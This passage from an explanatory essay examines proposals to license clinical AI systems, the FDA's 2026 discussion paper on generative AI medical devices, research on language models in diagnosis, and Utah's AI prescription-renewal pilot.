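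Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a related proposal, *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, in JAMA in April 2026. It mainly covers systems that plan and carry out tasks without human supervision, whereas Bressman and colleagues start from nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who work with doctors. Bergman explained the plan to Penn LDI with the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its physicians. The system would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the USMLE, the American medical licensing examination, and pass any relevant specialty examinations. It would then treat a set number of patients at the clinic while clinicians reviewed the cases. Its first licence might let it take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician, and would expire after a year or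 two.

The proposals also differ on who should oversee AI clinicians. Bressman and colleagues would prefer a federal digital licensing board, but say existing bodies could divide the work, with the FDA assessing systems before sale and state medical boards handling discipline. Bergman and colleagues want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by fees from developers. The office's certificates would bind the states, but states would keep control of matters such as supervision and enforcement.

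The proposals also differ on what receives the licence. Trang (2025), in *FDA approval for AI isn’t working. What about medical licenses instead?*, reports that Bressman and colleagues would have developers obtain a licence for the base model, the general-purpose model on which companies build products. Bergman's licence would apply to a defined role in a particular setting. His version seems safer, because two hospitals could give the same model different instructions and different access to patients' records, and one could end up with a much worse system.

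### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which takes up the idea of examining AI as clinicians are. On the paper's web page, the agency states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy change. The agency also leaves open whether it already has the legal power to do what the paper describes. It asked 26 questions and accepted comments until 19 October.

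The FDA usually judges software by testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but a device that accepts free text may have too many of both for this to be practical. DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) compares the problem to medical school, where students graduate without being tested on every situation they will meet.

The paper first rates risk on two axes. One is how independently a function acts, with four levels: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under supervision, and acting alone. The other is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The fullest public account of the examples is *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that takes companies through FDA review.

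| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| Acts alone | Antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not lower its rating. The FDA would also consider how a conversation develops, since a chatbot might begin with general facts about insulin and end by telling the patient to change her dose. Sending every patient to the emergency department would count as a fault, and sending too few patients there would too.

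Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA doesn't say which generative AI functions count as medical devices, how much evidence it would want for each part of the grid, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes.

### The examination and the clinical tests

The FDA suggests ten areas of testing as the equivalent of a board examination, and would choose among them according to the device's use and risk. Three concern safety: recognising emergencies, staying within the approved scope even when users push beyond it, and expressing uncertainty. Four concern clinical skill: medical knowledge, gathering information, calculations such as doses, and communication. Two cover whether the system answers consistently when someone rewords a question and whether it works equally well for different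 groups of patients. The last, for systems that carry out tasks, covers whether they detect tool failures and stop for human approval before doing anything irreversible.

The examiners would test the finished product as patients or doctors will use it, not only the underlying model. Graders, including any that are language models, would have to be independent of the developer.

The FDA calls the next stage *clinical confirmation* and describes five methods, in increasing order of rigour:

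- testing the system on real patients' past records
- *shadow deployment*, in which it runs during real care but staff don't see its outputs
- consultations with actors trained to play patients
- having clinicians judge its handling of real cases
- a prospective study, which follows patients from the start and may assign them at random

Not every device would need a prospective study. The evidence expected would depend on its place on the risk grid.

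The FDA also has to decide what score is good enough. The passage quoted in Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* suggests comparing many devices with "a panel of qualified clinicians" or "a median clinician in practice". The choice could determine whether a system passes. If a typical general practitioner correctly diagnosed 75 of 100 test cases, a panel of specialists 90 and the system 80, the system would pass against the general practitioner and fail against the panel. If the panel's consensus also served as the answer key, the system would lose marks whenever it was right and the panel was wrong. For a system that advises doctors, the FDA might instead measure how well the doctor and system perform together, which would at least show whether the doctor catches the system's mistakes.

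The agency's critics disagree about how new this is. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do, under names that could cause confusion. She thinks the FDA has skipped the earlier question of how a developer should define what a system with such varied outputs is supposed to do, which has to be answered before anyone can set a pass mark.

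In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, accepts the two axes but objects to testing for "competency". It says the word implies general, human-like ability, and it would prefer tests of each task the device will perform. The Chamber has an interest in lighter regulation, and it also asks the FDA not to presume that tools for patients are riskier than tools for doctors. But its objection to "competency" is a good one, because a language model's skill at one task may not predict its skill at another as well as a doctor's usually does.

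### Testing less before sale and more afterwards

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the maker monitors it closely afterwards. Makers might repeat the original tests from time to time, have clinicians review a sample of real cases, and watch for a decline in performance.

Innolitics strongly supports this trade. A study done before sale tests one version of a system on one group of patients, and paying for it can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she was glad to see the emphasis on monitoring because current standards are too loose, but she did not say monitoring should replace earlier tests. Lenz points out that the FDA has offered similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them.

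Sampling can be a slow way to find rare errors. Suppose a system treats 10,000 patients a month and makes one dangerous mistake in every 1,000 cases. If clinicians review 1 per cent of its cases, they will see 100 a month and should expect to find one such mistake in about ten months. By then the system will have made around 100. Reviewers could do better by concentrating on high-risk cases, and some mistakes would be discovered because patients got ill. In the meantime, patients still face a risk that more testing before sale might have removed.

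### The limited role of explanation

None of the FDA's ten areas tests whether a system can explain how it reached an output, or whether its explanation is faithful. In some related areas, examiners would use the system's behavior in test cases to judge whether it considered enough possible diagnoses and asked sensible follow-up questions, and whether the way it communicates encourages people to trust it too much.

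The paper mentions opacity mainly as a reason to change the method of assessment. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA cites research that found generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for the current device rules. The researchers propose an examination and supervised practice, a remedy in the spirit of the Validation View.

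Explanation could still affect how risky the FDA considers a system. The agency is considering whether tools for patients carry more risk because patients are less able to judge an output. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA connects this question with the existing exemption for software whose advice clinicians can review independently. A device that gave doctors reasons for its advice that they could check might therefore get a lower risk rating and need less evidence, though the FDA has not said that it would.

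An earlier panel of the agency's advisers, which met in November 2024, gave explanation more attention. The panel said developers should be open with users and warn them that a generative system may not reproduce its output or reasoning, RAPS reported. If a system gives different reasons each time someone asks, a doctor can't take any one set of reasons as an account of how it generally works.

The discussion paper also includes something like the "institutional explanation" that Theunissen and Browning proposed. Companies that make base models could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file describing a model's design, the sources of its training data, its known failures in health care and its test results for different groups. Device makers could refer to the file in their applications. This information would help the regulator, but the doctor using the device would not necessarily see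 it.

The licensing proposals mainly require tests, supervised cases, monitoring and someone to hold responsible. The published outlines do not include a duty to explain individual decisions. This omission matters most in supervised practice, because a supervisor who can't rely on a language model's stated reasons has to assess each patient independently.

### Passing an examination and treating patients

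Bergman's pass mark is the median human score. Many people who score below it still become doctors, but current language models can probably reach it easily. An early version of ChatGPT reached a passing score on the USMLE in 2023, and today's models are far stronger. If every serious AI candidate passes, the exam can screen out very poor systems but can't help a hospital choose among the rest.

High scores can also depend on the form of the question. In 2025, Suhana Bedi and colleagues took 68 questions in the style of the licensing examination and replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers". A doctor who had worked out the answer should still have chosen correctly. The accuracy of the six language models they tested fell by about 9 to 38 percentage points. It fell least for the models that wrote out their reasoning first, which suggests that newer models may be less sensitive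 to such changes.

Another study from 2025, by Shreya Johri and colleagues, turned examination questions into conversations. Given a written case summary and a list of options, GPT-4 chose the right diagnosis 82 per cent of the time. Without the options, its accuracy fell to 49 per cent. When it had to question a simulated patient and then name the diagnosis, it was right only 26 per cent of the time. A doctor has to find the relevant facts, whereas examination questions supply them and leave out most others.

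A team led by the University of Oxford tested language models with real people in the role of patient. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

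| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a language model did no better than the control group. Many left out important details when they described the symptoms. The models often mentioned a relevant condition, but people did not always include it in their answers. Neither exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients had predicted these failures. The FDA should take that last result seriously, because simulated patients could be a tempting, cheaper replacement for human test patients.

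The participants were not ill, and might have tried harder if they had been. The models, which included GPT-4o, are also old by now, and a newer one may be better at asking for missing details. In a study published in 2025, patient-actors consulted either AMIE, a system Google built for medical conversations, or one of 20 primary care doctors by text, in 159 scenarios. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, including diagnostic accuracy. But the actors had learned their cases, and the doctors were not used to consulting by text.

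In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, reported on a larger study of 39,849 visits to 15 of those clinics. Some clinicians had a language model that checked their notes in the background and flagged possible mistakes. In the cases that independent doctors reviewed, these clinicians made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. Of the patients whose clinicians had the tool, 3.8 per cent later said they were no better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

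This study is useful evidence for using a model as a clinician's assistant, though one of the organisations behind it made the model. A clinician examined every patient, so the study can't show whether the model could have treated them alone. These studies support the FDA's plan to require more than an exam. They also suggest testing each system with the kind of person who will use it, since a system for doctors could do well in Nairobi and still be of little use to a patient at home.

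### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah began letting an AI system renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions before any of these proposals had become law. Doctronic, a health technology company, runs the system. A patient confirms online that she is in Utah, chooses a drug that a doctor has already prescribed and answers clinical questions. The system reviews her prescription history. If it approves the renewal, the prescription goes to a pharmacy, and if it is uncertain, it refers her to a doctor. According to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review, the pilot covers 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and injections. Each renewal initially cost $4.

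The plan was for doctors to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which the system would approve others in that class by itself. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) describes a first phase in which a doctor reviews every decision before it reaches the pharmacy, and a second in which doctors would review decisions afterwards, when the patient might already have taken the drug.

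Even if doctors found no serious error in 250 renewals, the true rate could be as high as 1.2 per cent, by the calculation used earlier for tests without a failure. That would mean up to 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. The company also told regulators that its system had matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent care cases, so it disagreed with them in four. Doctronic reviewed those cases itself. Deciding how to treat a new sore throat is also a different task from noticing that a patient should stop taking a drug she has used for years.

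Utah's Medical Licensing Board was not consulted before the pilot began. On 20 April 2026, a majority of its members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They argued that, for safety, licensed practitioners should oversee renewals. At an earlier meeting, members had objected that the company renewed prescriptions without seeing patients, which some considered practising medicine without a licence. They also questioned some of the drugs on the list and asked who would be liable for harm. The chair, Alan Smith, said he feared that nothing would happen "until we have some deaths".

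The state refused to suspend the pilot. Its officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the company had adopted many of their suggestions, but the state's letter did not say what the reviewers concluded overall. The officials mainly argued that the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a doctor reviews every decision. Utah News Dispatch's *Medical Licensing Board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program* (2026) reported the same reason in May. The doctor's review addresses the board's worry about current patients but not about the second phase, which would remove that safeguard.

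The dispute had reached the national press by July. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) described Utah as the first state to let a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor. That description fits the programme's aim better than it fits the first phase, as state officials had described it. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah had waived the requirements and the FDA had signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

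Utah's pilot with Doctronic has several parts of a licensing scheme. The state defined its scope, doctors supervise its early work, and the company has malpractice insurance. But it has no independent examination, and the body that disciplines doctors had no say in the design. Utah's AI policy office, which made the agreement, can relax rules for AI companies and also has to decide whether this one is safe enough to continue. A separate licensing board would find it easier to stop the pilot.

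### Whether a doctor should review every decision

The argument in Utah is partly about safety and partly about whether reviewing every decision defeats the purpose of using AI. Bergman argues that using AI to help existing clinicians has limited benefit because their number limits how many patients they can see, and having them see more may worsen burnout. He thinks only systems that handle some care with little or no supervision would make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of doctors.

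The number of patients a doctor can cover by reviewing an AI system's work depends on how long each review takes. A doctor who spends 20 minutes on each patient sees 24 in an eight-hour day. If an AI system conducts the visits and she spends 4 minutes reviewing each one, she can cover 120 patients, but only 32 if a proper review takes 15 minutes. A rule that requires a doctor's approval therefore tends either to add little capacity or to lead to very quick reviews.

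Quick reviews may also add little safety. In the trials with GPT-4, doctors who used the model did not clearly do better than the model alone, and reviewers can do harm by overruling a very accurate system too often. These results weaken the assumption that a doctor's signature makes an AI decision safe. But they come mostly from written cases in which the system already had the facts. A doctor who meets the patient might notice that she is confused or has lost weight.

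Physicians' groups have opposed removing doctors. Commenting on the Utah pilot, John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, said that AI without physician input poses serious risks to patients and clinicians. Critics also worry that people with addictions could learn which answers get them a prescription. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, calls the system "infinitely safer than a human doctor". The 500 cases the company reviewed cannot support that claim.

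The supporters of licensing are more cautious than Oskowitz. Bressman and colleagues wrote in 2025 that letting AI practise independently "may still be a stretch". Bressman has since called for evidence about patients' health, costs and access to care, and about harms that are harder to measure, such as clinicians losing skills or never learning them. Bergman says recent trials show that what AI does well overlaps with the core thinking in primary care. But this overlap is not evidence that patients do as well when AI treats them without supervision, and his own example keeps a clinician in charge of prescribing at first.

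A system that works alone would hand difficult cases to a person, as Doctronic's is meant to do. Safety then depends on whether the system detects the cases it can't handle. It may never refer a patient who gives a reassuring but wrong answer. Before anyone removes the reviewing doctor, a trial could randomly assign patients to reviewed or unreviewed care for one low-risk task and compare their outcomes. If both groups did equally well, it would be hard to justify making patients wait for a doctor's signature.

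### Federal and state authority

In the United States, the FDA regulates medical devices and the states regulate the practice of medicine. An AI system that prescribes could come under both, or neither, if each leaves it to the other. In January, the FDA said the Utah pilot fell outside its authority. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, said Utah would handle its own part and leave the rest to the FDA.

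*The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for states from the Cicero Institute, a think tank, would make this division permanent by treating clinical AI as a type of health care provider. A company could operate for two years on a provisional licence, with a cap on some of the damages injured patients could claim. The state would have to decide on each complete application within 90 days. Some of the bill's risk categories are much more lenient than the FDA's. Advice to a patient about a chronic condition would generally need no licence, and that could include advice to change an insulin dose, which Innolitics lists among the FDA's high-risk examples. Calling a product a service in state law would not exempt it from federal device law, although the FDA could choose not to enforce that law.

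Bergman wants one federal standard, partly to avoid this kind of variation. States are considering more than 250 bills on AI in health care, and he points out that only Congress, not a president's executive order, can override them. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would allow AI systems to prescribe without a human's approval. A later draft bill from Senator Bill Cassidy, the PATIENT AI Act, would divide responsibility for health AI between the FDA and the federal office for health information technology. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* reports that the draft would also let the FDA assess software changes on a rolling basis. Cassidy invited comments until 1 December 2026.

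More than 500 people and organisations commented on the FDA's discussion paper, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that their advice varied widely. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the paper would inform future guidance. Covington warns that this guidance could take months or years, since the main guidance on AI devices came years after the FDA's first discussion paper on them in 2019. In the meantime, the agency may develop its policy through decisions on individual products.

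It has had few chances to do so. The same spokesperson said the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI device. Innolitics counts one, an UpDoc product that the agency cleared in December 2025, but says the product's conversation with the patient is based on a fixed protocol. These plans mostly don't cover general-purpose chatbots, so a patient who found a licensed system too cautious could ask an unlicensed one the same question.
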